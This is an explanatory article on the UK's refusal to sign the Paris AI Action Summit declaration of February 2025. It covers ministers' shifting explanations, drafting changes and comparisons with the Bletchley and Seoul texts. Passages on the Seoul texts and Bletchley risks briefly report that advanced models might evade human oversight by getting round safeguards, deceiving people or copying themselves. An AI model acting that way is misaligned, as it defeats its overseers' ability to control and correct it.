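# Why the UK said it did not sign the Paris AI declaration of February 2025

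## The Paris AI summit of February 2025 and Britain's place in it

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. On the second day, the French presidency released the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a short list of shared aims better known as the Paris statement or the leaders' declaration. About 60 governments and international organisations signed it, including China, India, Japan and every member of the European Union, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

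Reports variously give 57, 58, 60 or 61 signatories. The first French list numbers 58 states but includes Estonia twice, so it names only 57. The list that the Prime Minister of Canada published adds Cambodia, making 58 states, and reaches 60 by also counting the EU and the African Union Commission. Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025) gives a total that matches neither list.

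Many other governments did not sign either, as participants came from more than 100 countries and the longer list of signatories has 58 states. But every G7 member except Britain and the United States signed. So did the other three members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Any security concerns those three governments had did not stop them from signing.

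### What it means to sign

The host government of a summit drafts the declaration, circulates it to the participants and publishes it with the names of those who agree to it. Signing means little more than agreeing to be listed, because parliaments do not ratify the declaration and courts cannot enforce it. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note of 4 February, classed the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument".

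According to the same note, EU governments authorised the European Commission on 2 December 2024 to negotiate on the Union's behalf. The Commission then showed drafts to their delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January, collected written comments, and submitted a final version on 4 February. Work on the governance part had started well before that. The Indian and French officials Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that they co-chaired a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, which met for seven months to look for points of consensus.

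British officials took part in the preparations too. The prime minister's spokesman said on 11 February that the government had "worked with the French throughout this process" (The Independent, *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*). If the government saw drafts on roughly the EU's schedule, it had about four weeks to ask for changes, and most of the text is very unlikely to have surprised it.

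One part of the text did change late. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which delegations received on 7 February, mentions work towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". By 11 February, a weaker sentence that takes note of discussions in other forums had replaced it. Negotiators were apparently still bargaining over the governance paragraph in the last four days. The list of signatories also stayed open for a while. The Élysée, the French president's office, said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters.

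The statement created no legal duties, so Britain cannot have refused to sign in order to avoid one, and its motives must have been political. A government may think a text is wrong or too empty to endorse, dislike a phrase that critics at home could quote against it, or want another government to notice that its name is missing. The list of signatories does not show which of these applied in February 2025. Finding out requires looking at what ministers said, what the text contained and what else Britain was willing to sign.

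A government could also express doubts about the statement without refusing to sign it. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every EU delegation voted to endorse the statement, and that Italy attached a reservation. Italy wanted to decide later whether to join the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", one of the projects the statement announces, "as there are not enough details about it available to date". This complaint about clarity was similar to Britain's, though it concerned a single project and went into the EU's own minutes. Italy then signed the statement in Paris.

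### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Britain started this series of summits in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration (Livermore, 2025), which addressed the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where AI companies made voluntary safety commitments.

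France changed "Safety" to "Action" in the summit's title. The Council of the European Union told member governments that the scope would be "broader than that of the previous two summits", with five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole agenda at Bletchley, now came mostly under "trust in AI". The organisers also put the first International AI Safety Report under that heading. Governments had commissioned this scientific review of AI's risks after Bletchley, and it appeared on 29 January 2025.

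The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants, whereas Bletchley had brought together 29 governments and a handful of companies. Much of the news was about money. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, announced nearly €110 billion of private investment in AI in France, and the European Commission launched a €200 billion investment initiative. Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest projects such as open datasets, started with $400 million. The environment was a new theme. France and two United Nations agencies led a new Coalition for Sustainable AI, and according to the Paris statement, this was the first summit in the series to discuss AI and energy.

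Opinion on the summit's new course was divided. A commentary from eTrade for all called the summit a success because it moved the debate from safety towards innovation and the public good, while acknowledging that its statement was more modest than those from Bletchley and Seoul and lacked two key players. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and several researchers who work on AI risk were disappointed for similar reasons, so a government that thought Paris had neglected the hard questions would have shared that concern with credible experts.

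Britain's refusal was bound to draw notice, though, because the country had founded the summit series and was now staying out of its third declaration, which commends the Bletchley summit by name. British ministers had also raised expectations. Livermore wrote in his letter that the UK was "set to play a key role" in Paris the following month. The letter is dated 27 January 2024, but it must be from 2025 because it refers to events later in 2024.

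### The British government at the start of 2025

Labour had been in power since July 2024, with Keir Starmer as prime minister. It had inherited an AI policy that focused heavily on safety, and was adding a strong emphasis on growth.

Labour's main inheritance was the AI Safety Institute, a government body that Sunak had launched in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, to test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with its American counterpart. Livermore wrote that the government was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute and to making it a statutory body, which would give it a legal basis that a later minister could not simply remove. Eighteen days after the date of his letter, DSIT renamed it the AI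 Security Institute.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto had also promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's programme, repeated the idea more cautiously, but no bill had appeared by the time of the Paris summit.

The government moved faster on the growth side of its policy. On 13 January 2025, four weeks before the Paris summit, it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for using AI to raise productivity and improve public services. According to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, the technology secretary had commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur with close ties to the technology industry who became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. Clifford had also worked on AI safety, helping Sunak prepare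 the Bletchley summit.

The Labour government that considered the Paris statement wanted to attract AI companies, regulate the largest of them and test their models. Little in that programme required it to refuse to sign. The statement's aims include making AI innovation thrive and using AI for sustainable growth, and a Labour minister could have proposed much the same.

Starmer did not go to Paris. The Guardian reported on 5 February that his absence risked upsetting Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and would deprive him of a chance to speak to people close to Donald Trump, since Vice President JD Vance was likely to represent the United States. Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, represented Britain. Two other ministers in his department (DSIT) are also relevant to what followed: Feryal Clark, the junior minister for AI and digital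 government, and Patrick Vallance, the science minister, who sat in the House of Lords and was a former government chief scientific adviser. Most statements to the press came from the prime minister's office, known as Downing Street or No 10.

None of the four holds the same post today. Starmer resigned in 2026, and Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July. ABC News' *UK leader Burnham gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters* (2026) lists Kyle, by then business secretary, among the ministers Burnham removed. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Liz Kendall, the last technology secretary, also left. Narayan, previously the junior minister for AI, now attends Cabinet. Vallance stepped down as science minister but within days became chair of a new AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's *AI to power change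 at the heart of government*, and now reports directly to the prime minister.

DSIT no longer exists. Burnham divided its work among other departments, and under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026 the AI Security Institute and overall AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, thought the reorganisation might have spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to keep control of it. The new prime minister is still interested in international agreement, however. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a news story of 30 November, Burnham urged nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

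### Timeline, 7 to 14 February 2025

- 7 February: EU officials announced that all member governments had approved the Paris statement, in a vote that closed the evening before, and circulated the text with a small change to its title.
- 10 February: The AI Action Summit opened at the Grand Palais in Paris.
- 11 February: Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation of AI. France published the statement without a British or American signature. Starmer's spokesman at first declined to comment on "live" discussions; the government then gave its two reasons, governance and national security.
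- 14 February: DSIT renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

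## What the British government said, from February to July 2025

Before Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico on Monday 10 February that Britain "was in negotiations" and "engaging fully with the French", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. American objections to the wording were already public by then. Kyle also called the United States an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely". Taken at face value, these remarks suggest that Britain decided only within about a day of the text's release. But the government may have decided earlier and kept quiet out of courtesy to the host.

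### The afternoon of 11 February

On Tuesday No 10 gave no explanation at first, but it had given several by the end of the day. While the discussions in Paris were still "live", the prime minister's official spokesman, the civil servant who briefs political reporters, said at Westminster that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives" that served its national interests. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025), a Press Association story on the radio station's website, carried the remark at 13:54. The remark gave no specific reason for not signing, since any government could say the same about any document, including those it signs.

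In those first hours, Downing Street said that Britain "hadn't been able to agree all parts of the leaders' declaration", according to an early version of the BBC report. The BBC dropped this phrase from its later version, after the government gave its reasons, but the same idea came up again in Parliament in March.

Reporters wanted to know whether Britain had refused because the United States had. The spokesman was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* (2025), although accounts of those reasons had been circulating since at least the day before. The same story quoted an unnamed government source, who complained that the declaration wasn't strong enough on security and did not reflect Britain's approach. The Guardian was still reporting then that neither country had explained its refusal.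 Journalists therefore seem to have heard the complaint about security from an anonymous source before No 10 put it on the record, and the source apparently did not mention global governance.

The government had a prepared statement by 16:54. LBC printed part of it in *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), and The Times printed the longest version in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*. The spokesman said Britain "agreed with much of the leaders' declaration" and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris that day. He said Britain did not sign the declaration because it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security" and how AI threatens it. He added that security would stay central to the future of AI, and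 that Britain looked forward to discussing it further.

The explanation changed slightly when reporters asked follow-up questions. A No 10 spokesman now said Britain had not signed because the declaration "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". The spokesman no longer claimed not to know the American position, and instead denied that it mattered: "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest".

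The prepared statement and the follow-up answer gave somewhat different reasons. In the statement, Britain objected to what the text left out. In the answer, it objected that the text differed from British policy, and it mentioned "opportunity", a word that was not in the statement and that the government had just used in the title of its plan for AI and growth. Someone who read only the statement would conclude that Britain had wanted a tougher text, but the line about opportunity, read alone, might suggest the opposite. Downing Street may have held both views, since a declaration can be too thin on security and also too unfriendly to growth.

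A reporter also asked whether the government was worried about upsetting France. The spokesman said "No" and added that Britain had always been "clear-eyed" about the need to build safety into AI from the start, which was why it continued to support "our AI Safety Institute". The institute's name changed three days later.

That evening Feryal Clark, the junior minister for AI, gave yet another explanation. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex at 19:36, quoted Clark as saying there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". This is different from saying that the declaration did not go far enough. Clark may only have been speaking loosely, but said something very similar in a considered written answer a few weeks later.

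### The next morning

Alex Norris, a communities minister with no responsibility for AI, defended the decision on Sky News on 12 February. Asked whether Britain was siding with the new American administration, Norris said no: "We make decisions based on what's best for the British people." Norris added that ministers "speak as one voice", so Britain's message would have been the same whoever had gone to Paris. Norris gave no reason related to the declaration's content in the remarks quoted in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* (2025). No 10's first response, at lunchtime the day before, had been similar.

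The two reasons were nevertheless becoming the standard line, and a government spokesperson repeated them to Sky News the same day. In *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, Carroll (2025) asked what the government thought everyone else was missing. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, suggested hackers breaking into computer systems, AI agents running out of control on the internet, and terrorists getting help with biological weapons. These are reasonable guesses at the "harder questions around national security", and they overlap with what the AI Safety Institute was set up to test for, but no minister confirmed that Britain had them in mind.

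### Two written answers

Members of both Houses then tried written questions, which oblige a ministry to publish an answer, though not necessarily an informative one.

In the first question, on 12 February, a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of the declaration and whether it intended to suggest any amendments. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, replied on 26 February. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records, has the full text of his four-sentence answer. Vallance wrote that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team, that it had agreed with much of the declaration, and that it remained a very close partner to France and an "eager participant" in future summits. He also repeated the sentence from the No 10 statement that gave the two reasons, changing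 "didn't" to "did not".

Vallance ignored the part of the question about amendments. It was in one sense too late to ask, since France had already published the signed text, but he could easily have said what changes Britain had asked for while the text was still a draft.

Clark's answer of 7 March is the more revealing of the two because it includes a short account of the negotiations (Parallel Parliament, 2025, also under the main heading *Artificial Intelligence*). An MP had asked how the refusal might affect Britain's international reputation. Clark did not assess this, but listed forums where Britain remained active, including the G7, the G20, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. Clark also wrote that Britain had "worked hard to agree text in the Leaders' Declaration" that would reflect its "commitment to balance opportunity with security". Unfortunately, Clark added, "we were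 not able to reach agreement on all parts of the declaration".

If this is accurate, British officials asked for something in negotiations over the wording, and someone, presumably the French hosts, turned it down or offered too little. It would also mean that the disagreement was limited to certain passages. This account fits what Downing Street told the BBC in the first hours of 11 February, and it is at least as old as the two reasons.

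Clark, however, did not repeat the two reasons, global governance and national security, and mentioned "security" only as one side of a balance. Within nine days, the same department had published two explanations of one decision, with almost no overlap in their central sentences. Britain may have asked for firmer language on governance and national security, failed to get it, and then described this in one answer as a gap in the text and in the other as a failed negotiation. That is probably the most natural reading, but no minister ever connected the two explanations.

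### Baroness Kramer's question

The refusal next came up in the Lords on 29 April, after Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, asked whether the government planned to introduce a general law on AI that year. Vallance replied that the government was still committed to legislation and would launch a consultation later in 2025, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of debates.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, noted that the government had declined to sign the Paris declaration, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe. He asked how confident anyone could be that its AI bill would require those things. He said Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul communiqué, and asked whether it was now going backwards.

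"Most certainly not", Vallance answered, citing the AI Security Institute's work on new models, its publication of its methods and its cooperation with similar bodies abroad. Vallance said Britain was "at the forefront of this, not in the following stream". This was a weak reply to the question about the bill. A few minutes later Vallance told another peer that the bill would deal with artificial general intelligence and "new, cutting-edge AI", and would leave ordinary uses of the technology to existing regulators. That would have been a better reply, because a bill that narrow was never going to require AI in general to be open or inclusive, whether or not Britain had signed in Paris.

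Then Baroness Kramer, another Liberal Democrat, asked why Britain had not signed and "which words the Government wanted removing from that declaration to make it acceptable". Vallance said he was "very happy to write" to Kramer with "the precise details of that", and went back to discussing the AI Security Institute.

Kramer had assumed that Britain objected to words in the text. The two reasons, that the declaration was unclear on governance and thin on security, suggest that Britain wanted to add words instead. If those were the only reasons, Vallance could have replied that Britain wanted nothing removed and listed what it wanted added. That he did not is weak evidence of other reasons, because ministers routinely offer a letter when they do not have the details to hand, and the question before the House that afternoon was about legislation. Still, Vallance had signed off an answer on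 the same subject two months earlier, and his promise of "precise details" suggests that he believed there were some.

No letter from Vallance to Kramer appears to have been published, though Kramer may have received one privately. Kramer had not raised the matter with Vallance in the chamber again by March 2026, when Hansard's online index *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer* (2025) still listed only their April exchange.

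### The letter of 24 July

The Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked a simpler version of Kramer's question on 7 July, during an exchange about AI and the news media. He named some of the countries that had signed the Paris statement and asked why Britain had refused. Baroness Twycross, the minister from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, replied that the government wanted "to get this right and for AI to work for everyone", mentioned its work to protect existing rights, and offered to write, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

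This time a letter did appear. Twycross (2025) wrote to Effingham on 24 July and promised to place a copy in the libraries of both Houses, which is how such letters normally become public. All four sentences in the paragraph about Paris come from the statement No 10 gave reporters on 11 February. The letter changes "We agreed" to "The UK agreed", adds "on AI matters" after the reference to international partners, and removes "today". It keeps the closing remark about looking forward to further discussions of security, although the summit had taken place more than five months earlier.

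The rest of the letter is about domestic law. Twycross confirmed that the government still intended to legislate on AI, and wrote that any legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". This seems to be a reason to care about international agreements, but the letter does not explain why the Paris statement was not part of that approach.

Twycross was a culture minister responsible for gambling and heritage, and a minister answering for another department's decision would naturally ask that department for its agreed wording. The reply shows that this wording had not developed since February.

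### What stayed the same and what changed

The government's four fullest statements on the refusal compare as follows.

| Statement | The two reasons | Balance of opportunity and security | Failure to agree on text | Other Paris agreements mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 10, 11 February | Yes | Only in follow-up answers | No | Sustainability, cybersecurity |
| Vallance, 26 February | Yes | No | No | None |
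| Clark, 7 March | No | Yes | Yes | Sustainability, cybersecurity, AI and the workforce |
| Twycross, 24 July | Yes | No | No | Sustainability, cybersecurity |

In all four statements, the government said it agreed with much of the declaration, so officially it did not object to the document as a whole. It also seems unlikely that a government opposed to the whole idea of "inclusive and sustainable" AI would have said this four times.

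The other three rows are consistent because officials reused one paragraph, so the July letter does not independently confirm what the government thought in February. It shows only that nobody wanted to change the government's line. Clark's March answer was written separately and is the only one of the four to describe what happened in the negotiations. Clark was also the minister for AI, and had spoken of disagreement over parts of the text on the day of the declaration. The March answer probably deserves more weight than the widely quoted sentence as evidence of what went wrong in Paris.

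None of the known explanations came from Kyle, who had represented Britain at the summit and described the talks as a negotiation the day before. His speech in Munich on 14 February was about the AI Security Institute's new name.

### The words Britain disputed

Nobody in the government has publicly identified any wording in the Paris statement that Britain wanted to change. No minister has explained what "practical clarity on global governance" would have looked like, or which "harder questions" belonged in the text. Italy was more specific when EU governments voted on the statement, naming in its reservation the one project it found unclear.

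The government may have kept quiet for innocent reasons. Governments usually treat drafts of a summit text as confidential, and a list of rejected British proposals would have embarrassed Macron, with whom ministers were trying hard to appear friendly. It would also have invited comparison with whatever the Americans had asked for. A less flattering possibility is that no particular wording was decisive, and that ministers or No 10 made a political choice that officials then had to justify. The public statements are compatible with both explanations. Clark's reference to working hard on the text favours the first. No 10's slow start on 11 February, when it had a refusal but not yet an explanation, fits the second a little better, though this is weak evidence because press offices are often slower than negotiators.

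Twycross's letter is the fullest known official account. The Commons seems to have taken even less interest than the Lords. Clark's written answer is the only known ministerial statement there about the refusal, and no oral exchange is known.

Nobody asked about the Paris statement when Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, shortly after returning from that year's AI summit in New Delhi. In the transcript, the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Lord Rook asks about rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with Washington was leaving it less connected to other countries. Narayan calls the United States "a very key ally", but says he also met Australian, French and Norwegian ministers in India. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee,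 asks why the AI Safety Institute changed its name. Narayan's description of how the summits developed goes from Bletchley Park to New Delhi without mentioning those in between.

Three weeks later Onwurah's committee questioned Vallance, the minister who had promised Kramer the details, about science diplomacy. The 84 numbered questions in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) dealt with research budgets, quantum computing, government contracts and the price of medicines. On 23 June 2026 the Lords held a session of questions on the global governance of AI, the subject of the first of the two reasons. This time Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records no question about Paris from any peer.

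## How the two reasons compare with the text of the declaration

Ministers never identified the wording they disputed, but the Paris statement is short enough to check against their explanation. It has six numbered paragraphs and about 800 words. The first two paragraphs introduce the summit and its inclusive approach. Paragraph 3 lists six priorities and three projects: a platform for public-interest AI, work on AI and energy, and a network of observatories to study the job market. Paragraph 4 covers global governance, paragraph 5 covers safety, and paragraph 6 lists forthcoming conferences. Britain's two reasons, on governance and national security, therefore mostly concern paragraphs 4 and 5, which total about 200 words.

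### What paragraph 4 offers on governance

In paragraph 4 the signatories recognise the need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" on AI governance, meaning talks that include companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. They call for "a global reflection" on subjects that range from safety and innovation to gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection, and take note of discussions in other forums. In the last sentence, which is more definite, they reaffirm a commitment to start two United Nations bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and to align existing efforts to avoid duplication.

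This paragraph of the declaration does not specify which organisations should write technical standards, test powerful models, or step in if a company released a dangerous one. It sets no deadlines and imposes no duties. Paragraph 3 acknowledges nine existing initiatives and institutions, including the OECD, the G7 and the African Union's AI strategy, but does not explain how they fit together. One of the declaration's six priorities is "reinforcing international cooperation to promote coordination in international governance", which gives cooperation little purpose beyond coordination itself.

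Meyer (2025), in *The Paris AI Summit*, made much the same complaint. Meyer, an ambassador turned academic, found "little guidance on how and where" the dialogues would happen. He was also unimpressed by the two UN bodies, comparing them to the habit of setting up a royal commission to study a problem. Governments had already agreed to both bodies in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy that Meyer describes as universally endorsed. Since Britain had accepted them then, it is unlikely to have objected to them in principle.

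The best support for Britain's complaint comes from the summit's own organisers. Singh and Verdier, who co-chaired the working group on governance, reported that its discussions were "inconclusive" on how to make countries' standards and policies work together and how to reconcile global rules with national and regional preferences. They thought AI clearly needed a designed system of governance, but acknowledged that the group had not properly debated this. 29 states had not settled these questions in seven months, so the leaders' statement was unlikely to answer them.

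The mix of signatories may also explain the vagueness. Besides states, the list France first published has 15 organisations, among them a European consumer group, the university Sciences Po and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. It is hard to assign regulatory duties in wording that both Japan and Hugging Face can sign.

Britain's first reason describes the text accurately. It is less convincing as an explanation for refusing to sign, because Britain had previously agreed to language that was nearly as loose. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), from a summit that Britain hosted, countries resolve to cooperate "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". That phrase appears three times with no indication of which forum should do what. The countries say only that they "should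 consider the importance" of proportionate regulation, and that their approaches may differ.

The Bletchley Declaration was still somewhat more practical than the Paris statement. Its agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based national policies. The countries also agreed to support a research network and to meet again in 2024. The Paris signatories looked forward to four events, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, but not to the Indian summit that came next. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* also observed that the text did not really ensure that the summits would continue. The Paris statement was therefore weaker than the Bletchley Declaration on governance, but not by much.

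### How the governance paragraph changed

The organisers seem to have started with higher hopes. Before the summit, MLex's *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* reported that a draft closing statement pointed to an international consensus on governance. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported that by 4 February the drafters had lowered their ambitions more than once. They had scaled back the way forward on global governance and the passages on human rights, job protection and the environment, and had given the UN more prominence and the OECD less.

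The last known change was to the sentence about mapping AI governance. In the AI Action Summit text of 7 February, the participants "worked towards a mapping". In the final version, they drop that claim and instead take note of "efforts and discussions" by others.

Transformer's *Leaked* published an earlier draft, dated 30 January, that already contains the sentence taking note of other discussions. The final text therefore went back to the January wording, rather than simply getting weaker in its last four days. The mapping sentence must have been added after 30 January or come from another strand of the drafting. EU governments had commented on the drafts, so the mapping sentence may have been a European addition that was dropped in the wider negotiation, though this is a guess.

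Singh and Verdier's group mapped the areas that governance should cover, to find gaps and overlaps. It then reviewed what the main international organisations were already doing, based on those organisations' own descriptions. The rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check what the organisations had told them. They gave it instead to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the people putting the Global Digital Compact into practice. The review was probably the most practical document on governance to come out of the summit.

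None of this shows what Britain had asked for. The final text was vaguer than the 7 February version, which fits Britain's complaint about "practical clarity", but no known evidence links British negotiators to either sentence. Restoring the mapping sentence would have done little to address that complaint, because the sentence described past work and set out no next steps.

The other late changes were smaller. The organisers filled in the number of participating countries and added a footnote naming nine founding members of the public-interest platform. Italy, which had complained about the lack of detail on that project, is not among them. The organisers also added a footnote linking the "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a long-running UN process on digital policy. The rest of the wording is the same as on 7 February.

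Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* described the final statement as identical to the leaked draft, which is nearly right. Almost the same text that Britain rejected on 11 February had therefore been circulating for at least 12 days. If British officials had the same draft, they had known for that long how little it contained on governance or security. A late change to the text was probably not the reason the decision came late.

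### The civil-use footnote

The word "security" does not appear in the six paragraphs of the Paris statement. "Secure" appears twice, both times in a list of adjectives that includes "ethical" and "trustworthy". A footnote to the title limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

The footnote was in the text by 7 February. It does not appear in the copy of the January draft that Transformer published, but footnotes easily get lost when someone pastes a document into a web page.

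The appeal to previous summits is only partly right. The Bletchley Declaration has no such limit, and neither do the three Seoul texts, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. The nearest equivalent is in several Seoul passages that refer to "commercially or publicly available" AI systems. This wording would exclude a model an army had built for its own use, but other passages in the same documents have no such qualification.

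The footnote is a fairer description of what the summits discussed. In UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), written before the Bletchley summit, Labour MP Darren Jones divided national security risks into military and civil ones. He expected the military side to be "off the agenda" if China attended, which it did. The Bletchley declaration does not deal with weapons systems or armed forces. The Paris organisers seem to have put an unwritten understanding into writing.

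The footnote does not defeat Britain's second reason, because national security and military use are different things. If they were the same, it would have been odd for Britain to refuse to sign over the absence of a subject that everyone had agreed to leave out, as they had at two earlier summits. Military use means armed forces using AI, for example to choose targets or steer drones. A civil product can threaten national security without any army involved. For example, a company may sell a general-purpose model to students and programmers. A criminal group may use the same model to find weaknesses in a hospital's computers, or a terrorist may ask it for help with a pathogen.

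British officials made these dangers the core of the first summit, at Bletchley. The UK government's paper *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set out the meeting's scope, concentrated on two categories of risk from frontier AI. The first was misuse, where people might use a model to help with biological attacks, cyber-attacks or interference with critical systems. The second was loss of control, where advanced systems might no longer follow human intentions. Neither category depends on military use, so the Paris signatories could have discussed both without changing the footnote.

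Some uses of AI are hard to classify as "civil" or not, such as a hostile state's intelligence service using a commercial model to break into a power company. Britain's complaint may have been partly about threats from foreign states, in which case the footnote could have been a real obstacle. But Britain had not insisted on covering such threats explicitly at Bletchley or Seoul, and none of the four earlier texts contains the phrase "national security".

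The Paris text is also not entirely consistent about its limit. Paragraph 4 includes respect for humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, among the subjects for global reflection. Singh and Verdier listed "military use" among the issues that AI governance has to deal with. A government sensitive about its armed forces might have noticed this, though no British minister is known to have mentioned it.

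### Dangers in the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts

Nearly everything about safety in the Paris statement is in paragraph 5. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on AI safety, and note the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which mainly means false or manipulated content, and to continue work on transparency. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement, while the longer Bletchley Declaration uses it 18 times.

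The table compares the Paris statement with the Bletchley Declaration and with the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the most detailed of the Seoul texts.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Concern about risks in cybersecurity | Not by name | No |
| Biological weapons | Concern about risks in biotechnology | Yes | No |
| Chemical weapons | No | Yes | No |
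| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Models that evade human oversight | No |
| False or manipulated content | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
| Explicit limit to civil use | No | No, but some passages cover only commercial or public models | Yes |

At Bletchley, 28 countries including China and the United States accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later in Seoul, ministers recognised that a model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. They also described how a model might escape human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Paris statement has nothing comparable, although most of the governments that had agreed to the earlier wording signed it.

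At the Seoul summit, ministers had also planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The UK government's press release at the time, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds. In the Paris declaration, the signatories did not report any proposals, set a new date or mention thresholds.

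British officials could have cited this as an obvious example of a "harder question" that the Paris text avoided. It was specific and already agreed. But Britain and France had both signed the plan, and Britain had co-chaired the Seoul summit, so the lack of proposals cannot have been France's fault alone.

The Paris statement also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, as Knott points out. In Seoul, ministers had looked forward to the report's publication before the French summit, and it came out 12 days before. A sentence welcoming it would have taken the signatories very little effort, so leaving it out is better evidence of a deliberate change of subject than leaving out thresholds, which would have needed months of technical work.

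Paragraph 5 uses the same verb for the voluntary safety commitments as the leaders' declaration from Seoul, in which Starmer's predecessor and nine other national leaders agreed to "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" on the day companies made them. eTrade for all's criticism of paragraph 5, that "noting" the commitments was a very weak form of recognition in diplomatic language and barely better than ignoring them, therefore does not hold up. The Paris declaration was weaker than Seoul's because it lacked the text that accompanied that verb in Seoul.

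China's presence does not explain the difference either. Although China was not among the countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which addressed biological weapons directly, it had accepted the Bletchley wording on biotechnology, cybersecurity and control. The Paris drafters could have reused that wording with a reasonable hope that China would sign again.

The declaration refers to false information, which can be a security problem, but otherwise touches on national security only through general words such as "safe" and "secure". The UK's second reason, that the text did not "sufficiently address" national security, if anything understated the omission, since it implies that the text addressed the subject to some extent.

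### An inoffensive text and an empty one

Experts at the time seemed to disagree about whether Britain's objections were justified. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Carroll that the statement's only method for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless". When the January draft leaked, Russell had called its failure to deal with catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer.

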